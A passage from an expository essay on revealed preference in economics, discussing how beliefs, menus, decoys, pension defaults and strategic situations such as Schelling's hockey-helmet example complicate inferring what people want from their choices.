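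Manski's other example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Many proposers offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that people value fairness. Manski works through six types of proposer, combining two sets of preferences with three sets of expectations. Suppose there is £12 to split. A selfish proposer offers £3 if he thinks an offer of nothing has a 50% chance of acceptance and that the chance rises to 100% at £6. If he thinks the chance starts at zero instead, he offers £6, and so does a proposer with the same expectations who cares about both payoffs. Four of the six types offer half, and two of those four are selfish.

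Since the early 1990s, economists have increasingly asked survey questions about probabilities, such as the chances of job loss, crime, death and different levels of future income. Such answers would help a great deal with the two patients, though they would give only upper limits on how much each values success. If the first patient puts the chance of success at 10 percent, her refusal at a cost of 10 shows that success is worth less than 100 to her. If the second puts it at 80 percent, success is worth less than 12.5 to her.

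This remedy does rely on what people say, which economists have traditionally distrusted as evidence. People may also have no precise figure in mind, so Manski suggests letting them give a range. If the first patient says "somewhere between 5 and 15 percent", the upper limit on what success is worth to her could be anything from about 67 to 200. He also cautions that to predict what people would do in a new setting, an observer may have to know what they would come to expect there, as well as what they expect now. This caution matters for conditional revealed preference.

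### Telling people something new

The other remedy is to change what people believe and watch what they do. The best-known example is Jensen's (2010) experiment in *The (Perceived) Returns to Education and the Demand for Schooling*. In the Dominican Republic, most children finished the eighth grade, the last compulsory year, but only about 25 to 30 percent completed secondary school. A natural inference would be that the rest didn't much want more education.

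In 2001 Jensen surveyed households in towns and cities and found that men in their thirties who had stopped after completing secondary school earned about 41 percent more than men with only primary school. He also interviewed 2,250 eighth-grade boys, fifteen at each of 150 schools, and asked what they expected to earn with each level of education. On average they expected secondary school to add 329 pesos a month, but the measured difference was 1,299. About 42 percent of the boys expected it to add nothing.

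At a randomly chosen half of the schools, the interviewer ended the interview by reading out the measured earnings. Four to six months later, the boys who had heard the figures had raised their estimate of how much secondary school adds to earnings by 366 pesos more than the other boys had. Over the next four years they completed 0.20 more years of school on average. They were also 4 percentage points more likely to return to school the following year, although this was only marginally significant. The estimated effect on finishing secondary school was 2 percentage points and could easily have been due to chance.

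These averages hide a large difference between richer and poorer boys. Schooling rose by 0.33 years among boys from households above the median income, who were still quite poor, but barely changed among those below it, even though their beliefs had moved by about as much. Jensen suggests that poorer families couldn't afford school however much they valued it. He can't exclude the possibility that poorer boys started with lower estimates, so the same increase left more of them still thinking that school wasn't worth it. He hadn't designed the experiment to compare income groups, and the gap between them was statistically clear only for years of schooling.

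Jensen's results are good evidence that some boys left school because of what they believed about earnings, so their leaving did not show that they were indifferent to higher pay. The results are weaker evidence about how much of the low demand for schooling came from false beliefs, because the news closed only part of the gap between expected and measured earnings. The interviewers may also have encouraged the boys in other ways, although boys whose estimates rose by less than 1,000 pesos showed almost no gain in schooling. The study did not include girls.

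A later trial gave Dominican students similar information through classroom videos. The videos cut dropout by 3 percentage points, and the government then ordered every public secondary school to show them. Agte, Morales and colleagues (2026), in *Incentives, Information, and Reminders for Bureaucrats*, found that only 37 percent of schools following the standard procedure verifiably showed the videos, compared with 83 percent in the trial. If dropout had stayed the same at the other schools, that would not have been evidence about whether their students cared about earnings.

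The same difficulty affects an experiment in which information had very little effect. In *Major Disappointment*, Carrell, Lusher and Rury (2020) studied over 13,000 students at the University of California, Davis. Some received an email with one of three measures for popular majors: average salary, job satisfaction, or how often graduates found work related to their degree. Nearly half of first-year students there change their major, so there was plenty of room for an effect, but the emails had no detectable influence on what students chose. First-years who got the salary email were slightly less likely to switch to a better-paid major, but the difference was not statistically significant.

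Perhaps these students already knew enough, cared more about other things, or didn't take in the email. Carrell and colleagues call the email a much lighter touch than earlier interventions that did change students' majors. It may also matter that the students hadn't asked for the information. In an experiment on vaccine information, *Self-selection of Information and Belief Update* (2025) found that people's beliefs responded more strongly to information they had previously chosen to receive.

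A choice is better evidence of what someone wants if it stays the same when their beliefs change. Campus Technology's *Study* (2018) describes an experiment in which students who saw median earnings predicted an annual salary of $76,953, compared with $86,720 among students who saw no data. Seeing the data did not change which majors they chose. This suggests that salary wasn't decisive for them, but it doesn't prove it, because if the figures lowered a student's expected salary by about the same amount for every subject, even a student who cared only about money would have no reason to switch.

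Wiswall and Zafar (2015) combine the two remedies in *Determinants of College Major Choice*. They asked students for their beliefs, showed them the true figures, and recorded how the beliefs changed. They used those changes to estimate how much earnings matter compared with other considerations, such as the ability to complete the coursework. Earnings had a significant effect, but students' tastes for particular subjects mattered most. "Taste" in such a model can still include beliefs that the researchers didn't ask about. For example, a student who avoids engineering because she thinks the other students would be unfriendly will look like someone who dislikes engineering.

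## What was on offer and how it was presented

An observer who knows everything a chooser believes can still misread her if he doesn't know what else she could have had. Amartya Sen gave the standard example in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993). At a dinner party, the fruit basket reaches a guest when only one apple is left. She would like it but takes nothing, because it's rude to take the last one. If there had been two, she would have taken one.

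The guest takes nothing when offered one apple, but takes that same apple when there is a second one. Economists usually require that someone who picks an option from a long menu also picks it from any shorter menu that still includes it. Rubinstein and Salant call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it is equivalent to the weak axiom for someone who always picks exactly one option. The guest's choices violate it, although nobody would find them odd.

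A diner in Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's *Games and Decisions* (1957) changes his choice between two dishes when he hears what else is on the menu. He walks into a modest restaurant in a strange city, and the waiter offers him salmon or a more expensive steak. In a good restaurant he would have the steak, but he doesn't trust this one, so he orders salmon. Then the waiter comes back to say the kitchen also has snails and frogs' legs. The diner hates both, but he changes his order to steak because he thinks a chef who can cook snails can probably cook a steak.

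The snails on the menu changed what the diner believed about the steak, while the second apple only made it polite for the guest to take one. An observer can test both explanations by changing something other than the options. If the waiter admits that the snails come from a tin, the diner should go back to salmon. If the host mentions a crate of apples in the kitchen, the guest should take the last one in the basket.

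### What an observer can learn from a reversal

Sometimes a reversal reveals how a person chooses. Rubinstein and Salant describe someone who books a hotel in two steps. She first rules out any hotel that has fewer stars and a higher price than another, then applies a more complicated rule to the rest. Suppose she loves the sea and these are the hotels in town.

| Hotel | Stars | Price per night |
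|---|---|---|
| Grand | 5 | £150 |
| Plaza | 4 | £90 |
| Beach House | 3 | £100 |

When only the Grand and the Beach House have rooms, she picks the Beach House. Then a cancellation opens a room at the Plaza, which has more stars than the Beach House and costs less. She therefore rules out the Beach House and picks the Grand, which she likes better than the Plaza. The cancellation changed her choice, although she didn't want a room at the Plaza.

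Rubinstein and Salant prove that this procedure can account for someone's choices exactly when they meet one condition. If adding an option to a menu makes her switch from her old choice to something other than the new option, she must never choose the old one from any menu that includes the new one. An observer who sees her switch to the Grand can therefore predict that she would choose the Plaza if only the Plaza and the Beach House had rooms. If she chose the Beach House instead, the two-step explanation would be wrong. If the explanation holds, he can also infer that she likes the Beach House better than the Grand, even though she has just booked the Grand.

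Ridout uses reversals to study people who want an excuse to be selfish. Someone might choose between a 50 percent chance of $10 for himself and a certain $6 for a charity. He takes the gamble, which he could attribute to a taste for risk. He also takes it when the alternative is a 25 percent chance of $24 for the charity, since he could say that he dislikes long odds. When all three options are available, neither excuse works, because a generous person who liked risk would choose the $24 gamble and a generous person who disliked it would choose the certain $6. The person who wanted an excuse may then give to the charity.

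In Ridout's other example, a man can watch film A alone, film B alone, or film A in a room with a disabled stranger. Between the two rooms showing film A, he sits with the stranger. He chooses film B over sitting with the stranger, and he also chooses it when all three rooms are open. But between the two empty rooms, he chooses film A. In Ridout's model, he ranks film A alone first, film B alone second and the stranger's room last, and he picks the highest of the available options that he could defend with some respectable ranking. He can defend choosing film B as a preference for that film, but no respectable ranking puts watching film A alone above watching it with the stranger.

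An older and more permissive model fits the same choices even if he would rather sit with the stranger, other things being equal. Ridout excludes that interpretation only by adopting a sensible convention, which is to attribute choices to preferences as far as the data allow. The example also comes from a 1979 experiment in which the pattern describes the most common choices in groups of people. Ridout notes that a population with ordinary, varied tastes could have produced those data.

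### Describing the options more finely

Economists often reply to Sen that the observer has misdescribed the options. The guest turned down "the last apple" and would have accepted "one of two apples". These are different options, so she hasn't contradicted herself.

Beck discusses a case of Johanna Thoma's that needs the same repair. Someone drinks coffee one day because she prefers the taste. The next day she has an important meeting and drinks tea because she thinks it will leave her less nervous. An observer can make her choices consistent by replacing "coffee" and "tea" with options such as "coffee on a quiet day" and "tea before an important meeting". Thoma points out that people rarely hold such detailed attitudes. On the quiet day, she drinks coffee because she likes it, without comparing it to tea before a meeting.

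Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, apply a similar fix to a famous puzzle about risk. Most people choose $3,000 for certain over an 80 percent chance of $4,000. Most also choose a 20 percent chance of $4,000 over a 25 percent chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning divided by four. If only the money matters, and winning nothing has a utility of zero, the first choice implies that the utility of $3,000 is more than 0.8 times that of $4,000, and the second implies that it is less.

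The contradiction disappears if the description of each outcome includes what the other option would have paid. Winning nothing hurts more when someone has turned down a certain $3,000 than when she has turned down a ticket that would probably have lost. Koch and colleagues show that a ranking of these fuller outcomes can satisfy the axioms of expected utility, even when a ranking based on money alone does not.

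The trouble with this repair is that it can make any set of choices consistent. An observer can describe whatever someone chooses as "this option, chosen from this menu, on this day". The chooser then never faces the same option twice, so she can't contradict herself. The bread shopper who broke the weak axiom becomes consistent, and so does the student whose lunch choices formed a loop. But the observer can't predict what they will choose tomorrow, because none of their past choices involved the options they will face then.

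In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome proposed that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His example is Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But given a choice between home and the mountains, he chooses the mountains, because staying at home would be cowardly. These preferences form a cycle. Maurice can avoid it by treating staying at home after refusing Rome as a different outcome from staying at home after refusing the mountains, but Broome allows this only if it is rational to care about the difference.

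This means the repair no longer works in every case, but the observer can no longer tell from the choices alone whether Maurice is consistent. The observer also has to judge whether cowardice is a good reason to prefer one quiet week at home to another. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, concedes less, accepting only a "limited mentalism" in how an observer describes the options.

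Judgements about what is worth caring about can also change with the setting. Koch and colleagues discuss an objection involving two guns, one with a 1/6 chance of killing the person who must use it and one with a 1/7 chance. Suppose someone gives a death caused by switching to the safer gun twice the weight of a life saved by switching. If the guns' outcomes are independent, switching saves a life with probability 6/42 and causes a death with probability 5/42. Doubling the second figure gives 10/42, which makes the more dangerous gun look better, and that is absurd.

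Koch and colleagues then apply the same numbers to a judge's choice between releasing an arrestee and setting cash bail. In the example, bail reduces the total number of rearrests, but it also causes some people to be rearrested who would not have been if released. It isn't absurd for the judge to give those cases double weight and release the arrestee.

An observer who only wants to predict can use a looser limit than Broome's and describe the options by features that will come up again. If he says that the guest won't take the last of anything shared, he has to expect her to leave the last biscuit at a meeting and to eat the last apple in her own kitchen. Either prediction could be wrong, whereas a description that covers only that apple on that evening gives him no further predictions to test.

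### Decoys

Sellers can exploit the influence of menus on choice. In *Predictably Irrational* (2008), Dan Ariely reports asking students at MIT which subscription to *The Economist* they would choose. One group of 100 saw three options, and another saw two.

| Subscription | Three options | Two options |
|---|---|---|
| Web only, $59 | 16 | 68 |
| Print only, $125 | 0 | not offered |
| Print and web, $125 | 84 | 32 |

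Nobody wanted print alone for $125, because print and web together cost the same. But far more students chose the bundle when print alone was also offered. Print alone was a decoy, an option that is clearly worse than one of the others but not clearly worse than the rest. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported the effect in 1982 for products including cars, beer and restaurants.

Differences in taste can't explain these figures. A consistent student who picks the bundle from three options also picks it from two, so removing the decoy couldn't lower the bundle's share. If the two groups were alike, at least 52 students in 100 would change their answer because of an option that nobody takes. The students weren't spending their own money, though, and some may have resembled the diner who heard about the snails, treating the print-only price as evidence that the bundle was good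 value.

Later attempts to find the effect have had mixed results. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin (2014) found it when every product feature was given as a number, such as a durability score of 7.2. It usually disappeared when people could taste a drink or see a photograph of a hotel room. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn made 91 attempts to produce it and got a clear effect in only 11. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that a decoy works only if people notice that it is worse and don't already have a firm view about the trade-off.

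The results are mixed outside shopping too. Jennifer Trueblood and colleagues (2013) found a decoy effect when people picked the largest of several rectangles, but Mikhail Spektor, David Kellen and Jared Hotaling (2018) found that decoys could make the option they resembled less popular in similar tasks. Decoys probably influence people who are comparing numbers and have no strong preference. The evidence is much weaker for someone choosing a room from photographs, so an observer shouldn't assume that every unpopular option on a menu has distorted the choice.

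### Defaults

A default, like the ticked box on the commuter's form, can change behaviour a great deal. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) studied the pension plan of a large American health care and insurance firm. Until April 1998, new employees had to sign up to join. After that, the firm enrolled them at a contribution of 3 percent of salary unless they opted out. Under both rules, the firm added 50 cents to each dollar an employee contributed, up to 6 percent of salary.

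*Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) later used data from the same firm, in which 49.1 percent of employees participated in the pension when they had to opt in and 85.9 percent when they had to opt out. Madrian and Shea also found that many automatically enrolled employees kept both the default contribution and the default investment fund, a combination that few earlier employees had picked. An observer who looked only at people hired before April 1998 would conclude that about half wanted the pension, while one who looked only at later recruits would conclude that a large majority did.

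Madrian and Shea attribute this partly to inertia and partly to employees treating the default as investment advice. A default taken as advice changes employees' beliefs, so it is more than a frame. Goldin and Reck doubt that advice explains much. Employees who had not been enrolled automatically didn't move their contributions towards 3 percent, as they might have done if they thought the firm was recommending it. This is reasonable evidence, although people who had already chosen a rate may have ignored a rule for new recruits.

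Many workers who don't join a retirement plan at first join later. NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* graphs participation among workers hired before their employer introduced automatic enrolment. About 25 percent were in the plan after one month, 55 percent after two and 80 percent after twenty. Using the first month's figure to measure what workers wanted would have counted many who were only delaying as having refused.

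The long-run effect on savings is also smaller than the jump in participation suggests. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic increases in contributions, or both. (This is not the Choi who tested Dutch adults for consistency.) They compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after each change with 55,937 hired in the year before. Automatic enrolment alone, which four of the firms introduced, raised long-run saving by an average of 0.6 percent of income. The average across all nine policies was also 0.6 percent. Extrapolating from employees' first year, as earlier research suggested doing, would have given 2.6 percent.

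Part of the difference arises because employees who have to opt in raise their contributions over time and catch up. Employees also reject the automatic increases more often than earlier research implied. In a larger sample of 21 plans, 43 percent accepted the first increase and only 29 percent accepted the third. Many employees leave before they are entitled to keep all of their employer's contributions, and those who leave cash out 42 percent of the money in their accounts.

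The leavers may still have wanted to save. Someone who has just lost her job may need the cash, and American employers can pay out a balance below $1,000 if the employee gives no instructions, which is another default. Choi and colleagues had to assume that people who leave will behave the same way at their next employer, and they warn that nine firms is a small sample. Their estimates are of how much people save, so they don't conflict with Madrian and Shea's finding about who joins.

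### Choices from a menu with a frame

Yuval Salant and Ariel Rubinstein gave frames a formal treatment in *(A, f)* (2008). The observer records the frame f as well as the menu A and the choice, but must first decide what counts as a frame. In Goldin and Reck's example, someone chooses hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer. The season isn't a frame, because it changes which one she prefers.

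In their earlier work on lists, Rubinstein and Salant look at someone who takes the first satisfactory option, or the last option if none is satisfactory. Suppose a letting agent shows her four flats and two are good enough. She takes whichever of the two she sees first. An observer who ignores the order learns only that she sometimes takes one and sometimes the other. This pooled record satisfies the weak axiom, as if she were indifferent between them. If the observer also records the order, he can predict which one she will take.

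The agent can also test whether she chooses this way. He can cut the list in two, ask her to choose a flat from each part, and then ask her to choose between the two winners, presented in their original order. If she does choose this way, she should end up with the same flat as before.

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious rule in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009). Option A ranks above option B only if the person never chooses B when A is available, whatever the frame. The resulting ranking can't contain a cycle, provided the observer knows what the person would choose from a menu of all the options. If A ranked above B, B above C and C above A, the person could never choose any of them from a menu of all three.

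This cautious rule leaves many pairs unranked. The hotel guest chose the Beach House over the Grand on one menu and the reverse on another, so the rule ranks neither above the other. An observer who believed the two-step explanation would rank the Beach House higher, but as Goldin and Reck point out, such definite answers often depend on a choice between psychological models that fit the same behaviour.

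Bernheim and Rangel's rule, applied to pensions, doesn't rank the options for an employee who would follow the default whichever way it was set. In practice an observer can't identify these employees, because each joins the firm under only one default and the observer never sees what she would have done under the other.

### Estimating preferences across two defaults

Goldin and Reck found a way round this for groups. Suppose a firm randomly assigns new employees to one of two defaults, and 40 percent of those who have to opt in enrol, while 90 percent of those enrolled by default stay enrolled.

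Goldin and Reck assume that the 40 percent who opted in, against the default, would also have stayed enrolled if the firm had enrolled them automatically, and that the 10 percent who opted out would have stayed out if they'd had to sign up. Because the firm assigned the defaults at random, the workers under each default can stand in for those under the other, which gives the following shares of the whole workforce.

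| | Opts out if enrolled automatically | Stays in if enrolled automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Stays out if she has to sign up | 10% | 50% |
| Signs up if she has to | 0% | 40% |

So 50 percent choose the same way under both defaults, and four fifths of them choose to enrol. In general, if a share a enrols under opt-in and a share b under opt-out, the proportion of consistent employees who prefer enrolment is

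a / (a + 1 − b) = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8.

The zero in the table reflects an assumption that no one acts against the default in both cases, signing up when she isn't enrolled automatically and opting out when she is. Such people may exist, since some people resent being told what to do. Suppose they make up 10 percent of the workforce. They would then account for everyone who opted out and for 10 of the 40 percent who signed up. Only 30 percent of employees would be consistent, and all of them would prefer to enrol. Goldin and Reck show that people who act against the default in both cases always pull the estimate towards one half, so if they exist, the true figure here is at least 80 percent.

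The method also requires that consistent employees choose what they actually prefer. This requirement fails if somebody stays out under both defaults because she always gives too much weight to this month's spending money. Comparing the two defaults can't reveal her mistake because she makes it under both.

We can't tell from the figures what the other half prefer. They might all prefer the pension or all prefer to do without it, so the share of the whole workforce that prefers enrolment could be from 40 to 90 percent. If some employees act against the default in both cases, the range widens to 30 to 100 percent. Majority enrolment under both defaults would then not show that most employees prefer the pension. If 60 percent enrolled under one default and 70 percent under the other, as many as 70 percent could prefer to stay out.

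Four fifths of the other half might also prefer enrolment if some people are just passive about all paperwork. But people may also ignore the form because little is at stake for them, in which case the employees who follow the default could be much more evenly divided. Someone who gains a lot from the employer's contributions will sign up under either rule, while someone who expects to leave soon may not care enough to act.

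Making the default easier to overcome, without changing the pension, can reveal more about what employees prefer. Suppose the firm gives a random group of employees a much shorter form. Now 50 percent enrol under opt-in and 80 percent under opt-out, so 70 percent are consistent, 20 points more than with the longer form. Enrolment under opt-in has risen by 10 points, so half of the newly consistent employees prefer enrolment, compared with four fifths of those who were already consistent. The range for the whole workforce narrows to between 50 and 80 percent. This assumes that the shorter form doesn't change anyone's preference or make anyone less consistent.

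Goldin and Reck estimate that 63.2 percent of employees at the firm Madrian and Shea studied would make the same choice under both defaults, and that 77.7 percent of these prefer enrolment. Their conclusions about the other employees' preferences depend on how much they are willing to assume.

| Added assumption | Share of all employees who prefer enrolment |
|---|---|
| None, and some may act against both defaults | 35.0% to 100% |
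| No one acts against both defaults | 49.1% to 85.9% |
| Also, consistent employees are at least as likely to prefer enrolment | 49.1% to 77.7% |
| Also, consistent and inconsistent employees of the same age, sex, race and pay have the same preferences | 75.0% |
| Also, differences in what is at stake explain who follows the default | 69.2% |

The last two rows each add a different assumption to the second row, and the two assumptions needn't both hold. The data give some support to the third row, because the groups of employees with more consistent choosers also contained more people who preferred enrolment. The single figures in the last two rows are more precise than the choices alone could justify, but it's somewhat reassuring that the two assumptions give fairly similar answers.

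### Whether there is a ranking underneath

Goldin and Reck assume that every employee prefers one option, even those who follow whichever default they get. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden dispute this kind of assumption in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They consider a cafeteria customer who takes whichever is at the front, cake or fruit. Economists tend to treat this as a failure of attention or self-control that hides a stable ranking.

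Infante and colleagues ask what the customer would choose if he had unlimited attention, knowledge and willpower. They find no reason to think he would rank cake and fruit the same way wherever the staff put them. He could know exactly how the cake would affect his weight, notice where it had been placed, and still want it more when it was in front of him. He would have made no mistake in reasoning for the economist to correct.

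Bernheim replied to this line of criticism in *In Defense of Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2021). He accepts that people may form their judgements on the spot and form different ones in different settings. His method starts from what they choose and needs no hidden agent with a complete ranking. It sets a choice aside if the person misunderstood the options, and leaves a pair unranked if the remaining choices conflict. (Who should decide which choices to set aside is a further dispute.)

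This is a good defence of Bernheim and Rangel's rule, which was never meant to rank everything. It is less helpful to an economist who wants to say what the passive half of the workforce really prefer. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that someone can stop at the estimate for consistent choosers if she thinks inconsistent ones have no preference that matters. At the invented firm, she would conclude that 40 percent prefer to enrol, 10 percent prefer not to, and 50 percent have no ranking, though the firm would still have to pick a default for that last group.

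The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps in a person's preferences that she could fill in exactly one way from gaps she could fill in several ways and gaps she can't fill at all. An employee who hasn't looked at the pension might be certain to want it once she does. Another might end up wanting it or not, depending on whether she thinks first about old age or about the rent. If the shorter form gets this second employee to choose, an observer can't assume that her choice reveals a preference she already had.

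*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) studies how to learn what rules people want automated systems to follow, for instance in deciding whom to save. It considers people who rank the options in several ways, none of which overrides the others. Someone may want to save as many people as possible and also to save her family. If she has to choose between a thousand strangers and her mother, her answer may be arbitrary, and an observer who treats it as a firm preference will draw the wrong conclusion. In the paper's simulations, letting people say they were undecided could considerably reduce the number of questions needed to learn their preferences.

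An employer could add a box for "undecided" to the pension form, or change the terms slightly. Suppose the firm raises its contribution from 50 to 55 cents per dollar and makes sure everyone knows. An employee who was exactly indifferent should now enrol under either default. One who is torn between saving for old age and paying the rent will probably still be torn after a five-cent increase, and she may go on following the default.

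## What other people were doing

An employee can fill in her pension form without thinking about her colleagues, because her pension doesn't depend on what they choose. The commuter who drives to avoid empty streets is affected by what the neighbours choose, because their driving empties the streets, and some of them may be driving for the same reason.

Economists call a situation an equilibrium when each person's action is the best available to her given what the others do. Her action shows her best response to other people, and the result may be far from the outcome she would pick if she could choose for everybody. Neighbors who all drive might prefer that everyone took the bus and walked home together, but none of them can bring that about by leaving her own car at home.

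### Hockey helmets

*Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1973), takes the classic example from a *Newsweek* story. Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins had suffered a brain injury from a hockey stick in 1969, and the magazine listed reasons why professionals still played without helmets, including vanity, fear of ridicule and a belief that a helmet puts its wearer at a disadvantage. One player said it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he didn't wear one "because the other guys don't". He added that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one.

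The disadvantage alone could produce this result. Suppose one of two rival players goes bareheaded while the other wears a helmet. The bareheaded player gains an edge worth 3, perhaps because he sees and hears a little better, and his rival loses 3. Playing bareheaded also carries a risk of injury, which each player counts as a loss of 2. The middle column below gives one player's payoffs, and his rival's are the same with the roles reversed.

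| | The risk costs him 2 | He enjoys the risk, at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both wear helmets | 0 | 0 |
| Only he is bareheaded | 1 | 5 |
| Only his rival is bareheaded | −3 | −3 |
| Both are bareheaded | −2 | 2 |

If a player's rival wears a helmet, the player gets 1 by going bareheaded and 0 by wearing one. If the rival is bareheaded, he gets −2 by doing the same and −3 by wearing a helmet. He does better without a helmet whatever the rival does, and so does the rival, so both go bareheaded. Each ends up with −2 when he could have had 0, so both would vote for compulsory helmets in a secret ballot.

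The last column is for players who like the danger. They also go bareheaded whatever the rival does, but they would vote against the rule because it would cut their payoff from 2 to 0. A spectator sees the same match in both cases. Taking off his helmet always raises a player's payoff by 3 minus whatever the risk takes away, so we can infer from his choice only that the risk lowers his payoff by less than 3.

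The same problem affects a standard way of valuing safety. Taipei Times (2005) describes a worker who takes a risky job at $1,000 instead of a safer one at $900. An economist would normally infer that he values the extra safety at less than $100. But he may want the money for a house near a good school, and when every family has more to spend, they bid up the price of the same houses. He might gladly take the safer job if the other workers did too.

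Schelling also asks how many people in a larger group have to cooperate before those who do are better off than if nobody did. Suppose the league has hundreds of players who meet each other equally often, with the payoffs in the middle column. A player in a helmet loses 3 whenever he meets a bareheaded rival, so if more than a third of his rivals wear helmets, he loses less on average than the 2 he would lose if nobody wore one. A voluntary helmet club that large makes its members better off, but each could still gain 1 by leaving. A spectator who watches players desert the club therefore can't conclude that they wish it had never existed.

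The player in *Newsweek* may have been in a slightly different game. He went bareheaded because the others did, whereas a player who wants the edge would go bareheaded even if everyone else wore a helmet. Suppose there is no edge, but ridicule lowers a player's payoff by 3 if he wears a helmet when his rival doesn't. Going bareheaded is the best reply to a bareheaded rival (−2 against −3), and wearing a helmet is the best reply to a rival in a helmet (0 against −2). There are two equilibria, and players can be stuck in the worse one. Both players who fear ridicule and players who want an edge would vote for the helmet rule. They would behave differently if the league later repealed it, because those who fear ridicule would keep their helmets on and those who want an edge would take them off.

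### What a ballot adds

Suppose the spectator first thinks a player is equally likely to dislike the risk or enjoy it, at the values in the table. He uses Bayes' rule to update the odds, multiplying them by the probability of what he sees if the player dislikes the risk, divided by its probability if the player enjoys it. Both kinds of player are certain to go bareheaded, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay even, even after he has watched a hundred matches.

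Now he learns how the player voted. Suppose a player who dislikes the risk votes for the rule with probability 0.9, and one who enjoys it does so with probability 0.1. (Neither is certain, since a player may distrust the league or simply follow his captain.) If this player voted for the rule, the probability that he dislikes the risk is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

One vote has raised the spectator's confidence from 50 to 90 percent. A show of hands would raise it less, because players who enjoy the risk might vote for the rule to avoid looking reckless in front of an injured teammate. If they vote for it 60 percent of the time, the same vote raises his confidence only to 60 percent.

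The Taipei Times claims that real hockey players almost always support a helmet rule in secret ballots, but gives no source. The player in *Newsweek* said much the same, though a player can say this without acting on it. Schelling mentions that Don Awrey, after seeing Green's injury, announced that he would start wearing a helmet whatever anybody said, but people who watched the Bruins on television knew that he didn't.

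The spectator can't reliably tell how players would vote by watching what they do for money. If a team owner offered a bonus for wearing a helmet, the player who dislikes the risk would accept anything above 1, which is what he gains by going bareheaded, while the player who enjoys it would require more than 5. But someone who values the edge at 7 and counts the risk as a cost of 2 would also require more than 5, and he would vote for the rule. The bonus a player requires depends on the edge minus the cost of the risk, but only the risk affects his vote.

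### Outcomes nobody can choose alone

Some economists define the payoffs in a game by choices, just as they define preferences. Ken Binmore, a game theorist, asks what a player would do if he knew his rival had put on a helmet, and what he would do if he knew his rival hadn't. If the player would go bareheaded in both cases, Binmore assigns going bareheaded the higher payoff in both. On this view, it is nonsense to say that the player chose to go bareheaded because the payoff was higher.

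Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, objects that the player faces neither of these choices during the match, since he has to act without knowing what his rival will do. He adds that if the theorist may use choices from outside the game, he must also allow the choice between both players wearing helmets and neither wearing one, and the player would choose helmets. Lehtinen accepts that payoffs can describe what someone would choose in situations like these, but complains that this definition provides no method of finding out what they would choose.

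Some outcomes depend on more than one person's choice. Lehtinen borrows a case from Daniel Hausman in which Darcy decides whether to propose to Elizabeth. Darcy values marriage at 3, staying silent at 2 and a refusal at 1. Elizabeth values refusing him at 3 and accepting him at 1, so she would say no. Darcy knows this and stays silent. An observer who sees a bachelor making no effort to marry will conclude that he prefers being single, but Darcy ranks marriage highest. He can't show this by choosing marriage, because Elizabeth would also have to choose it.

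In a market, sellers' choices can keep a buyer from getting what she prefers. Stafford retells the writer Tom Slee's adaptation of George Akerlof's used-car example. A buyer would pay $14,000 for a reliable car and $10,000 for an unreliable one, but she can't tell them apart. If the odds were even, she would offer $12,000. Owners of reliable cars won't sell for less than $14,000, so only owners of unreliable cars would accept. Knowing this, she pays $10,000 and gets an unreliable car. Her purchase looks like that of someone who doesn't mind breakdowns, although she would have paid $4,000 more to avoid them.

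Lehtinen's complaint is a fair challenge to conditional revealed preference, which also relies on what people would do in situations that haven't occurred. In a few cases, experimenters have answered the challenge by creating the situation, or by having people commit in advance to what they would do in it.

### A choice for every level of giving

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative*, put 44 students in Zurich into groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens to keep or pay into a common project, and every token in the project paid each member 0.4 tokens. Giving a token therefore cost the giver 0.6 and earned the group 1.6. If all four gave everything, each would finish with 32 tokens instead of 20, but a student made the most money by giving nothing, whatever the others did.

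Someone who gives nothing in this game might care only about money, or he might be willing to match what the others give but expect them to give nothing. To distinguish these, the experimenters asked each student to make an ordinary contribution and also to fill in a table with 21 entries, showing how much he would give if the others gave an average of 0 tokens, 1 token, and so on up to 20. A die roll then picked one member of each group whose table would count, and the other three members' ordinary contributions decided which entry applied. Any entry could therefore cost the student real money. The groups played only once, so nobody had a reputation to protect.

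Of the 44 students, 22 gave more when the others gave more, and four of these matched the others exactly. Thirteen wrote zero in every entry. Six roughly matched the others up to 10 tokens, then gave less and less as the others gave more. The remaining three students' tables fitted none of these patterns.

Most entries by the 22 conditional givers were at or below an exact match, so in a group where nobody gave anything, most of them would probably have looked like the 13 who never gave. A few selfish people are enough to produce such a group. Suppose three people each match the average of what the others gave in the previous round, and a fourth never gives. If the three start by giving 12 tokens each, they each see an average of 8 and give 8 in the second round. Their gifts keep falling by a third, and by the tenth round each gives less than a third of a token. To an observer who arrives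 then, all four will seem not to care about the common project, although three of them would have kept giving 12 tokens for as long as the fourth did.

Fischbacher and colleagues tentatively suggest that this kind of spiral explains why contributions decline in almost all experiments with repeated rounds. The explanation holds only if people's tables stay the same as they gain experience. When the experimenters asked people for a hypothetical table at the end of the session, the answers were almost identical to their earlier ones, but people had played only one round.

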